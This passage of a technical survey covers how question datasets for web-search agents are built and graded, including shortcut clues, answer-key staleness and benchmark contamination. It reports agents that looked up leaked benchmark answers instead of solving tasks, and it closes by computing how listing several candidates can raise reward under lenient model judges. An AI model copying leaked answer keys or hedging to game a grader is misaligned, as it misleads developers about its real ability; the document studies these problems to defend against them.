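A frozen collection can also disagree with the key if the two come from different years. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that old snapshots penalise correct reasoning and reward made-up answers that happen to match the key. They mention a training system that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Saving the pages when the pipeline writes the question avoids the mismatch.

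SearchGym trains agents in a simulated web of fictional entities, which changes only if the developers change it. A program creates a graph of about 3,600 entities, a language model writes an encyclopedia-style page for each, and the pipeline produces about 41,000 questions from paths through the graph. For every link on a path, the pipeline tries 15 search queries and keeps the link only if at least five return the target page.

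An invented world also contains only what was generated for it, so a program could in principle count every valid answer. The search filter shows that an agent can find the intended path, but not that only one entity fits the question. The model that writes the pages could also accidentally create a second match by adding a detail that isn't in the graph.

A simulated web is cheap to search. On the live web, Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts each and three searches per rollout, takes 720,000 search calls and costs over $500. A model trained in SearchGym beat one trained on the live web by an average relative margin of 10.6% across nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner answer keys because the two models also trained on different questions. More than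 half of SearchGym's questions need at most three steps, far fewer than the hardest browsing questions require.

*DeepSearch-World* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger controlled environment, with 420,000 questions built from random walks between entities. Its search and page-reading tools are deterministic and reproducible, so the evidence doesn't change during training. However, a random walk can still miss other correct answers to a question, just as it can on the live web.

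Developers can also combine the two approaches. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), the WebSailor-V2 team used a simulator for quick experiments and a managed connection to the real web for final training. The answer keys for final training still have to be current.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces old questions with new ones instead of trying to preserve them. Its agents collect recent facts from the live web and write questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. Another agent checks these facts against other sources, because recent news is more prone to rumour. The main aim is to keep models from answering from memory, but the new questions also start with recently checked answer keys.

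The method uses a lot of compute. The benchmark's 800 questions took about 40,000 GPU hours, 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. At the same rate of 50 GPU hours per question, 10,000 training questions would take 500,000 GPU hours. Human reviewers examined 400 of the questions and judged that in 87.8% of them the evidence was correct, the question matched it unambiguously, and the answer followed. The reviewers worked from the collected evidence and didn't search for rival answers.

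New facts may also go out of date sooner than old ones. The instructions for choosing subjects favour things that appeared or changed in 2026, such as new products and newly appointed people, and many of these will change again. Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark yearly by removing questions that most leading models can answer without web access and adding new ones. This test doesn't check whether the older keys are still true. If an answer has changed and the models have learned the new one, their answers won't match the old key, and the outdated question will stay in the benchmark.

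## Questions solvable from one clue or from memory

A question built from a large graph, with a dozen clues and a true, unique and current answer key, can still take only one search to answer. An agent can use whichever identifying subset (a group of clues that leaves one answer) is easiest to look up. If it already knows the answer, it may not need to search.

Deng and colleagues designed their question-writing pipeline, FORT, around a formal account of this problem.

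### The cheapest route to an answer

The account starts with an idealised solver that never guesses and has no prior knowledge of the subject. It can search for a person's name only if the question or an earlier result contains it. It answers only once it has evidence that a candidate satisfies enough of the clues to rule out every other candidate.

Let I be the collection of all identifying subsets. For a subset P in I, let Q(P) be the smallest number of retrieval calls that yields evidence for every clue in P. The cheapest route then costs

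Q* = min { Q(P) : P in I }

If a question already has a unique answer, adding another true clue keeps every existing identifying subset and may create new ones, so it can lower Q* but never raise it.

Two quantities limit how low the cost of a given subset can go:

- Evidence dispersion, M(P), is the fewest calls that would retrieve all the evidence for P if the solver could issue any query from the start. It is small when one page supports several clues.
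- Dependency depth, dep(P), is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call needs a name or fact from the one before. If several routes exist, the one with the shortest such chain counts.

Together they give a lower bound:

Q* ≥ min { max(M(P), dep(P)) : P in I }

For any identifying subset P, the route with the fewest calls retrieves all the evidence, so it has at least M(P) calls. It also contains its own longest chain, so it has at least dep(P) calls. Its length is therefore at least the larger of the two, and taking the minimum over all identifying subsets gives the bound.

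The actual number of calls can be higher. Suppose two clues are on separate pages, and the solver can find each page only with a name from another page, a different one for each clue. Then M(P) and dep(P) are both 2, but the solver needs four calls.

### One-query collapse

Suppose the solver can use the question alone to write a query that returns evidence for an identifying subset P. That query is a complete route, so Q* ≤ Q(P) ≤ 1. Verifying anything takes at least one call, so Q* ≥ 1, and therefore Q* = 1.

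The proof doesn't depend on the number of clues or the size of the graph. For example, suppose the lighthouse table is split across four web pages, one each for dates, heights, tower colours and present uses. The original question needs all three of its clues (date, height and colour), so the shortest route takes three calls. If the earlier clue D, that the lighthouse is a museum, is added, nine groups of clues identify the answer, namely the original three together and the eight groups that include D. D alone is enough and needs only the page of present uses, so the longer question can be answered in one call.

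Q* is a minimum and doesn't predict what a real agent will do. D identifies the answer if only one museum fits it, and the idealised solver doesn't have to prove that no other museum does. A real agent may keep looking for another match, check the other clues anyway, or try several worse queries first.

### A year, a company and a queen

Deng and colleagues use recorded searches to illustrate the main risks. One question asks for a mid-twentieth-century year and gives four "threads". In that year, a convention on the protection of displaced persons opened for signature, an American television network broadcast its first regular colour programme in the last week of June, and two well-known martial artists fought in a country on the Paraná River. The fourth thread describes a UN agency. The agent's first query used only the television clue, and the results pointed to June 1951. The agent then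 treated 1951 as the main candidate while it checked the other threads.

When the answer is a year, it is hard to keep a single clue from revealing it, because every dated event happened in exactly one year. Here the broadcast alone identifies 1951, and so does the convention, which is commonly called the 1951 Refugee Convention. The clues about the UN agency make the question longer but don't narrow down the year.

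Another question asks for a holding company in the Pacific whose history goes back to businesses that a hotelier started in Apia, the capital of Samoa, in the early 1900s. The agent put the place, period, type of company and founder's trade into one query. A single snippet named Grey Investment Group and described it as a Samoan investment business with tourism interests and assets across the Pacific. Deng and colleagues use the term evidence co-coverage for cases like this, where one result supports several clues, which makes M(P) small. The snippet, as they summarise it, doesn't mention the founder or the early 1900s, so the agent had the answer before it had evidence for every clue.

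*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that ordinary descriptive clues make it easy for an agent to shortcut the search. An agent asked for a 2003 ballad by the singer Jay Chou that lasts over four minutes and features piano can submit all the conditions as one query and get a short list from the search engine, even though the question seems to require checking the songs one at a time. The effort therefore doesn't grow with the number of songs.

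The third example needs no search. The question begins with a coastal town that has a mechanical marvel from the age of telegraphy, moves to a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, and ends with a naval battle that led to the death of a legendary queen. The agent proposed Cleopatra before its first call, and a later query contained her name. This prior-knowledge binding doesn't change Q*, because the idealised solver has no memory, but it lets a real agent finish with less searching than Q* suggests.

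Deng and colleagues also warn that a searchable name or phrase in the question reduces dependency depth, because the agent no longer has to discover that name or phrase.

### Seven datasets compared

Nobody can compute Q* on the open web, so Deng and colleagues instead run a search agent on the questions. For each successful run, they record the number of retrieval calls, the round in which the answer first appears in either a search result or the agent's own text, and whether the agent names the answer before any result contains it.

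The sample has 200 questions from each of seven datasets. Five of the datasets come from pipelines described earlier, and the other two are MiroVerse-Voyager and DeepResearch-9K. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-397B as the solver. All columns after the first percentage column cover only successful runs.

| Dataset | Solved | Round in which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls | Answer named before evidence |
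|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 49.5% | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% |
| InfoSeek | 97.5% | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 99.0% | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% |
| OpenSeeker | 67.5% | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 94.0% | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| REDSearcher | 59.5% | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 60.5% | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% |

Questions in DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K need almost the same number of calls, but the answer appears on average in round 15.5 in DeepDive and round 3.4 in DeepResearch-9K. Most of the effort in DeepResearch-9K therefore comes after the answer has appeared. A pipeline that measured difficulty by calls alone would rate the two datasets as about equally difficult.

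FORT's answers appear much later than those of any other dataset, but it does less well on the last measure. Its rate is about the same as REDSearcher's (13 of 121 successful runs against 14 of 119) and five times InfoSeek's. InfoSeek's runs are short, which gives an agent fewer chances to guess, and its pipeline removes questions that a model answers from memory.

The diagnostics leave out failed runs, so the figures for DeepResearch-9K describe only the 99 questions that the solver answered, which may be the easier ones. The results also depend on the solver. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenSeeker's questions took 50.2 calls instead of 84.7, and the answer appeared in round 2.5 instead of 9.3. The diagnostics also favor FORT, because its pipeline revises drafts that a test agent solves in too few calls.

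The round in which the answer first appears is a rough measure, because a common answer such as "1951" can turn up on an unrelated page long before the agent has any reason to notice it. Deng and colleagues compared this measure with the effort required by the longest chain of dependent searches before the answer appeared. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.36 for FORT and 0.31 for the other data. The check for early naming is more reliable. Human annotators confirmed early naming in 89 of 100 flagged runs and found it in only 3 of 100 unflagged ones.

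### Training with and without shortcuts

If shortcuts weaken training, questions with fewer shortcuts should produce a better agent even when the runs are equally long. Deng and colleagues tested this with four sets of 3,000 successful runs by the same teacher model. They drew three sets from a pool of the six other datasets and one from FORT, then trained the same base model to imitate the runs in each set.

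| Training runs from | Retrieval calls | Round in which the answer first appears | Answer named before evidence | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets | 30.0 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7 |
| Six other datasets | 65.0 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7 |
| Six other datasets | 100.0 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100.0 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9 |

Going from 30 to 65 calls added 4 points, but going from 65 to 100 added only 1. Switching to FORT at 100 calls added another 3.2, which supports the idea that the kind of search matters as well as its length. But 3.2 points is about 40 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, and each score comes from one run, so chance could easily shift the difference by two points. The datasets also differ in subject matter and answer-key quality, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of shortcuts. Because the test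 trained agents to imitate successful runs, it also doesn't measure what happens when an agent finds shortcuts for itself during reinforcement learning.

A second experiment uses only one pipeline, FORT, which has six controls against shortcuts: it starts from closed loops of relations in Wikidata, prefers obscure entities, derives facts that no single page states, draws on varied sources, selects generic facts, and blurs names and numbers. Deng and colleagues removed these controls one after another and tested 3,000 questions at each stage. They also removed three of the controls separately.

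| Version of the pipeline | Solved | Retrieval calls | Round in which the answer first appears | Answer named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without obscure entities | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without blurring | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without all six | 92.0% | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1% |

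They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on runs from three versions. It scored 61.9 on BrowseComp with all the controls, 58.1 without the first three, and 54.9 without any. This is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the questions come from the same pipeline. But the runs also get shorter as controls are removed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of run length.

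Blurring the clues makes the largest difference of the three controls tested separately. Some of the drop in solved questions may occur because blurred clues fit a second answer, which would make the questions faulty as well as hard. This can't explain the whole drop, since the answer also appears later in successful runs.

### What agents already know

Models can answer many browsing questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six recent models on BrowseComp questions without tools, giving each model four attempts per question and counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. They would be lower with a single attempt, and some answers may have been lucky guesses. The test also doesn't distinguish general knowledge from exposure to the benchmark, which had been public for about a year.

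The researchers next gave models a search engine over the BrowseComp-Plus collection but removed every document that supported the answer. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents mainly use search to confirm their own ideas, and struggle when they find no confirmation. The instructions may account for part of the fall, because the models were told to make their best educated guess when they had no tools, but to avoid unsupported speculation in the standard prompt for search agents.

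The search records give more direct evidence. For every model examined, over half the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days to prevent models from answering from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The questions were about as hard for people as BrowseComp's: people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. Using recent facts therefore stops models from relying on memory, at least until developers train new models on those facts.

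Filtering out remembered answers has the same problem, because a question that one model can't answer from memory may be easy for the model a developer trains a year later. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* describes a check in which Qwen2.5-32B answered 2% of InfoSeek's questions correctly without searching, and the pipeline removed those questions. The larger Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning step by step, still answered 8.4% of the 52,138 questions in the dataset.

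An answer from memory can also be wrong, and searching doesn't always correct it. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted 1,350 runs by five agents into graphs that trace each piece of evidence from the query that found it to the final answer. In one run, the agent connected the clues to the singer Bruno Mars without evidence. It kept collecting facts about him even after finding some that contradicted the question, and answered incorrectly.

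Across all the runs, those that relied on unsupported prior knowledge tended to end in wrong answers. On BrowseComp, runs that left clues off the main path of evidence also tended to end in wrong answers. Sang and colleagues ranked each agent's runs by the share of clues on that path, and correct runs ranked above incorrect ones 76% of the time. When they instead ranked runs by the share of clues used in any search, including abandoned searches, the figure was 46%, no better than chance. A few agents still reached correct answers through memories they had not verified.

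### Deleting one clue at a time

A direct way to find unnecessary clues is to delete them and check whether the rest still identify the answer. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 600 questions about images. It links each clue to a relation or condition in the evidence graph, deletes it, and recomputes whether the remaining clues still lead only to the target. A search agent that doesn't know the answer also attempts the full and shortened questions with the same number of tool calls.

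He et al. call a clue redundant if the remaining clues still identify the target in the graph, if they provide another verified path to it, or if the agent solves the question both with and without the clue. They call a clue necessary only if deleting it removes the unique path and the agent no longer finds the target. The agent's failure isn't enough by itself, because agents also fail on sound questions. People review the unclear cases.

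The check found redundancy in 18.6% of the questions that reached it. In a separate test, an agent given the text but not the image found a shortcut in 27.1%. The team rewrote or discarded the affected questions. Human reviewers found that a solver could skip an intermediate step in about 10% of the candidate questions.

If the answer sets are known, deleting clues one at a time is enough to detect any redundancy. A question with ten clues needs only ten deletions, even though it has over a thousand possible subsets of clues. Suppose some smaller group P already identifies the answer, and clue c isn't in P. Deleting only c leaves a group that contains P and therefore identifies the answer too. So if every single deletion makes the answer ambiguous, no smaller group can identify it.

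Deciding which clues to delete is harder. In the lighthouse question with the museum clue, deleting any one of the four clues leaves a unique answer, so all four test as redundant. If the pipeline deletes the museum clue first, the date, height and colour all become necessary, and the question takes three calls. If it deletes the date, then the height and colour, the remaining museum clue is also necessary, but the question takes only one call. A pipeline should therefore delete the most selective clue first, and it must retest the question after every deletion.

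*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes a similar test that removes evidence instead of clues. A question passes only if a language model fails to answer it from memory, succeeds with all the evidence, and fails again whenever any one piece is missing. The paper also objects to lists of clues in general, because they turn research into filtering. It compares a question about a former footballer who presents a radio programme and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate, with the plain question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The answer to both is Graham Cornes.

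The plain question has a unique answer without any extra clues, because a person has only one father. It would be trivial to answer on the open web, so the benchmark uses a controlled copy of Wikipedia in which each entity on the intended path is visible only from the page before it. This makes the search long without making the question vague, but it works only where the developer controls the pages.

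### Why redundant clues are also useful

Removing every redundant clue makes the answer key easier to invalidate. A clue is necessary only if some wrong candidate satisfies all the other clues and fails that one, so a question with three necessary clues has at least three such candidates. In the lighthouse table these are Dunvarra, Skellin Rock and Hallin Ness. If blurring makes a clue vague enough to fit the candidate that failed it, that candidate becomes a second correct answer.

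When every clue is redundant, every rival fails at least two clues, so weakening any one clue can't make the answer ambiguous. The museum clue gives this protection but also creates the shortcut. A less specific clue can give the protection without the shortcut. Suppose Carrow Point, Port Evrin, Tarnhead and Osmer Bank are built of granite and the other four lighthouses aren't. A granite clue would rule out every near miss, but it would leave four candidates by itself and two when combined with any one of the original clues.

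| Clues | Fewest clues that identify Carrow Point | Answers if "1870s" becomes "late nineteenth century" |
|---|---|---|
| Date, height, colour | 3 | Carrow Point, Hallin Ness |
| The same, plus "now a museum" | 1 | Carrow Point |
| The same, plus "built of granite" | 3 | Carrow Point |

So a question can have a unique answer and still be difficult if the extra clue rules out the near misses without being rare. On the open web, the question writer has to find those near misses first.

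*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* proposes preventing overly strong clues by requiring that no clue's answer set lie entirely inside another's. This rule would reject the museum clue, because its answer set contains only Carrow Point, which is also in the answer set of every other true clue. But the rule allows two clues that together leave one answer, so a question with six clues could still need only two. Applying the rule also requires each clue's full answer set, which a pipeline rarely has on the open web.

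Another approach is to use many weak clues. Suppose there are a million candidates and the clues are independent. Eight clues that each fit 1 candidate in 10 leave 0.01 wrong candidates on average, so the question has about a 99% chance of a unique answer. Three clues give the same chance if one fits only 1 candidate in a million and the other two each fit 1 in 10. But the rare clue alone leaves only about one wrong candidate, while any three of the weak clues leave about 1,000. Using more clues also gives the pipeline more facts to get wrong. With a 2% error rate per fact, all eight are true in 85% of questions, compared with 94% for the three.

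## Wording that leads a search engine straight to the source

A clue that fits many candidates can still give the answer away if its wording matches the page it came from. Suppose the seed document for the lighthouse question is a local history page, which reports that the first keeper called the opening night "black as a cellar". Those words are common, and other keepers may have said much the same. But if the question repeats the phrase, an agent can search for it in quotation marks, which will return only pages with that exact phrase, possibly just one.

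Exact numbers and rare titles can lead a search engine to the source even without quotation marks. Many search engines score a page partly by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. In BM25, a standard method of this kind, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10 million pages, a word that appears on ten pages has six times the weight of one that appears on a million. A tower height of "34.27" can therefore count for more than several ordinary words in the same query.

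Deng and colleagues call such directly searchable details exposed constants.

### The union leader's quotation

One of their examples asks for someone who held a regional post in a large North American forestry union in the late 1980s. The question disguises most of the names. It says that the union's acronym could also stand for a water association or a wrestling organisation, and that the leader's city takes its name from an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear". Other clues mention an airport whose temperature readings help model evaporation from a lake, and a professional pickleball player who shares the leader's name. But the question also reports the leader's response to new provincial labour laws, that people there "want to work, not protest".

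In round two, the agent searched for "IWA union leader Kelowna 1980s" together with the phrase in quotation marks, and the results named Jack Munro, the keyed answer. The agent had already worked out the union and the city, and its query used neither the airport nor the pickleball player. The example doesn't show how much the quotation contributed, because a union has few regional leaders and the acronym, city and decade might have been enough without it.

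### Five ways to rewrite a detail

FORT, the pipeline from Deng and colleagues, has five strategies for rewriting names and values. A language model chooses among them based on the detail's type, distinctiveness and role in the question. The last column roughly shows what the new wording still allows.

| Strategy | Original | Rewritten | What still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader category | International Monetary Fund | an international financial institution | a few dozen institutions |
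| Range | 16,000 | more than ten thousand | any number above 10,000 |
| Property of the value's form | September 9 | a date whose month and day use the same number | 12 dates |
| Arithmetic | 17,921 | a five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20 | several hundred numbers |
| Exclusion | Canada | a country in North America that does not border Mexico | about 20 countries, counting Central America and the Caribbean |

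Categories and ranges let more candidates satisfy a clue, and overusing them creates second answers. Arithmetic can hide a number and still be a strict test. The arithmetic clue in the table describes a prime with a certain digit sum, and only several hundred of the 90,000 five-digit numbers fit it. Hardly any page would describe its figure that way, so an agent can use the clue to check a candidate but not to find one. However, the number must be exact and stable. If 17,921 were a citation count, one more citation would make the clue false.

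An arithmetic clue can also reveal too much when combined with other clues. In one FORT draft, the solver must name the director of a film whose running time is a three-digit number of minutes with digits that sum to 10. The film is from the same year as an aviation incident in which the Soviet Union shot something down, and the place where the incident originated had four runways. Those details identify the incident and therefore the year. The repaired version refers only to "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and the digits now sum to a multiple of 5. For films of 100 to 199 minutes, the new digit rule doubles the possible running times from 10 to 20.

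In the ablation described earlier, leaving names and values exact raised the solver's accuracy from 64.2% to 78.8% and moved the answer from round 16.1 to round 9.3. The exact wording had little effect on how often the agent named the answer before finding evidence, which makes sense if rewriting mainly affects what a search engine can match rather than what a model has memorized.

### Search engines that match meaning

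Paraphrase is less effective against dense retrieval, in which a model converts queries and pages into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The engine returns the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. A clue that the keeper "compared the darkness to an underground storeroom" shares almost no words with "black as a cellar", but a dense engine could still match them.

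Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of engine by submitting each complete BrowseComp-Plus question as a single query. The table shows the percentage of relevant pages that each engine returned from the collection of about 100,000 documents.

| Pages to find | Results counted | BM25 (words) | Qwen3-Embed-8B (meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with evidence for a clue | top 5 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Pages that contain the answer | top 5 | 1.4% | 18.5% |
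| Pages that contain the answer | top 100 | 6.1% | 55.8% |
| Pages that contain the answer | top 1,000 | 17.3% | 83.5% |

The question writers had avoided obvious search terms, which largely defeats BM25. The dense engine, which has 8 billion parameters, still ranked more than half of the answer pages in the top 100. A 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family ranked 30.5% of them in the top 100. Wording that hides a page from one engine may therefore not hide it from a better one.

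Evidence pages are harder to find on the open web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence pages in the dense engine's top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%.

The comparison may also understate how well word matching can perform. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that settings suited to long documents raised BM25's recall by 76.8% when a search agent used it on the same benchmark. A gain of that size would still raise the 6.1% in the table only to about 11%.

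BM25 consistently beat the dense engines on another benchmark, which comes from *SAGE*, a retrieval study that shares its name with the question-writing system mentioned earlier. The study attributes the difference partly to document length, because the dense engine in BrowseComp-Plus reads only the first 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of each document, and partly to how agents break questions into queries. A pipeline should therefore test its wording against both kinds of engine.

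Rewording can do little to hide the source of a question whose clues all come from one page, because an accurate description of that page stays close to it in meaning. Even when a paraphrase doesn't lead the search engine to the page, the agent may work out what it refers to, as it did when it turned the grizzly-bear clue into "Kelowna".

### Testing a question against its source

A pipeline can easily test for copied wording because it has the seed document. One way is to find the longest run of text that the question and the document share. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, use this measure to detect web pages that contain a test question:

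overlap = length of the longest shared run / length of the question

This ratio works poorly for a single copied clue. The Munro question has about 140 words, so if its source shares only the five-word quotation, the overlap is less than 4% of the words. Dividing by the 26 words in the quotation's sentence gives 19%, which is easier to notice. The rarity of the shared words also matters. "In the southern interior of the" is a longer phrase from the same question, but it would be useless as a query.

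Another test is to submit the whole question as a query, then each clue separately, and see whether the seed document or the answer appears near the top of the results. With a dense engine, this can catch paraphrases as well as copied words. A question with six clues takes seven queries, so a set of 10,000 such questions takes 70,000. At the price Zhang and colleagues estimated in SearchGym for live searches, those queries would cost about $50.

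Deng and colleagues did a similar check on recorded searches, using GPT-5.5 to examine 400 successful runs, half on FORT questions and half on questions from other open datasets. The model matched each clue to the searches that concerned it and flagged the clue if the results left only one or two plausible answers. FORT had a lower share of flagged clues than the other datasets. This method depends on which queries an agent tried, so it can miss a clue that would have worked as a query.

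Single-query tests can also miss questions that are easy to search, because agents can write better queries than the clues themselves. The query that found Munro combined two decoded names with a copied phrase. *Glasseek* uses a solver to catch such cases. If the solver finds the answer in too few turns, the pipeline examines the successful run and weakens or replaces the conditions that were easy to search.

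### When the question set is online

Rewriting a question doesn't help if someone has published the rewritten version with its answer, because the agent can then search for the question itself.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, measured how often this happened with three Perplexity search agents. The study looked for copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The rates were about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the published one.

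To check whether the affected questions were just easier, the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which analysed logs from 21,730 agent runs, also found agents looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks.

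*Glasseek* reports a newer audit of five models on BrowseComp. A program flagged runs that tried to reach benchmark-related sites, and a model judge then checked whether the retrieved text closely matched the question. The table compares accuracy before and after the researchers blocked those sites and restricted access to local files.

| Model | Affected runs | Accuracy on affected runs, before → after | Drop in overall accuracy |
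|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 5.1 points |

The overall drop is roughly the share of affected runs multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them, so for Agents-A1 it is about 5 points (0.112 × 45.1). Apodex-mini lost little because it could answer most of its affected questions anyway. In one run, an agent guessed that its question came from a dataset, searched for the exact wording and found the stored answer, "1988-96". It had already found those years in independent sources, so seeing a leaked answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it.

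Finding the question without the answer may not help an agent at all. Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Accuracy was 84.4% when its searches returned only links to benchmark-related sites. It was 61.7% when the agent also read a page with the question or its context but no answer, and 97.5% when it read a page that gave the answer too. The three groups of questions may differ in difficulty, but the number of suspicious web addresses clearly doesn't measure how many answers leaked.

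### Open training sets

The same leak could affect training. *Glasseek*'s developers published their training data on Hugging Face, and the OpenSeeker and REDSearcher teams released theirs there or on GitHub. If another developer later trains an agent on one of these sets and gives it live web access, the agent may be able to find the answer keys online.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often this happens during training. The rate may well be lower than for famous benchmarks, whose questions also appear in papers, evaluation logs and discussions of errors. But training repeats each question, which gives more chances for a leak. If 3% of rollouts reached a published answer and the leaks were spread evenly across questions, about 22% of questions would have at least one such rollout in a group of eight (1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22). The share would be lower if the leaks were concentrated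 on a few questions.

An agent that copies the published answer gets the full reward, even if the key is false. Agreement between a solver and the key is normally evidence that the key is right, but not when the solver copied its answer from the published question-answer pair.

Blocking known copies is the usual defence. *Glasseek* blocks dataset pages, code repositories and web addresses that contain a benchmark's name, and applies the same rules to search queries and results. Deng and colleagues block Hugging Face when they evaluate agents. A training set needs its own blocklist, because a filter for "browsecomp" won't block a page named after the training set. Blocking a whole site can also remove legitimate evidence, such as the documentation needed to answer a question about software.

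Han and colleagues warn that blocking one site leaves copies available on others. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find and exclude the data, but the team found copies with the string removed. They recommend several layers of filtering, including a search for the exact question in whatever the agent retrieves. The overlap ratio is better at detecting a full copy of the question than a single copied clue, because a page that reproduces the entire question scores close to 1 wherever it is hosted. A translated or thoroughly reworded copy would still get through.

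## How model judges grade final answers, and when listing several candidates pays

The reward depends on how the model judge grades the final response, whether the agent found its answer by searching, remembered it or copied it from a leaked file. The judge usually gets the question, the answer key and the response, and returns a verdict that the training program converts into a number. It doesn't search the web, so it can only compare the response with the key. The verdict on a hedged answer, one that names several candidates, depends on the grading instructions, which differ a good deal between projects.

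### Judge designs

In one common design, the judge extracts a single final answer from the response and then compares it with the answer key. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) prints such a prompt. The judge writes down the exact final answer, or "None" if there isn't one, then explains any meaningful difference from the key and answers yes or no. The prompt allows a small margin of error for numbers but requires a "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity. *LiveBrowseComp* uses nearly the same wording. Its judge accepts abbreviations and aliases but rejects imprecise or partly correct answers.

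A response that lists three lighthouses should fail under these instructions because it has no single final answer. But the prompt has no rule for lists, and the judge has the key when it extracts the answer. It may extract the one name that matches the key and then correctly mark it as a match. Extracting the answer in a separate step, without the key, would be safer.

*AgentGym2* (2026), an agent benchmark, uses a judge that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A response can express doubt and still be correct if it includes the whole answer key and nothing incorrect. One acceptable response names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that the answer needs double-checking. A response that added a third, wrong name should fail.

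Other judges compare the response with a list of stored answers. *ARBOR* (2026) counts a response as correct if it matches any one of them, and *DeepMMSearch-R1* (2025) gives the same instruction to the model that calculates its training reward. But *ARBOR*'s prompt doesn't specify how to grade a response that itself lists several answers, so that is left to the judge.

Some judges give partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that Amazon researchers trained with a judge that scores answers anywhere from 0 to 1, so partly correct lists and descriptions earn part of the reward. But the judge's score for the same answer can vary. Small differences in score can also have large effects if training rescales the rewards within each group of rollouts. In a group of 16, an answer that scores 0.1 while the others score 0 would then get the same weight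 as if it had scored 1. Chang and colleagues turned this rescaling off.

*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) instead uses five fixed levels, from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (fully correct) in steps of 0.25. These are meant to spare the judge from making fine numerical distinctions. The judge receives only the extracted final answer and has instructions to ignore any commands in it, such as a request to mark it correct. Any score above 0 also earns a bonus for searching, which reaches 15% of the answer reward at 30 tool calls.

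### What a list of candidates is worth

Suppose an agent has run out of searches on the lighthouse question. It gives Carrow Point a 40% chance of being the keyed answer, Skellin Rock 25%, Hallin Ness 15%, and all other answers a combined 20%. If it answers only Carrow Point, its expected reward is 0.40. If the judge accepts any response that contains the key, naming all three doubles the expected reward to 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.80 without any new information.

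The table compares this judge with some alternatives.

| How the reward treats a list that contains the key | Best candidate only | Best two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 of the reward | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 of the reward | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| F1 score on shared words | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| No reward | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

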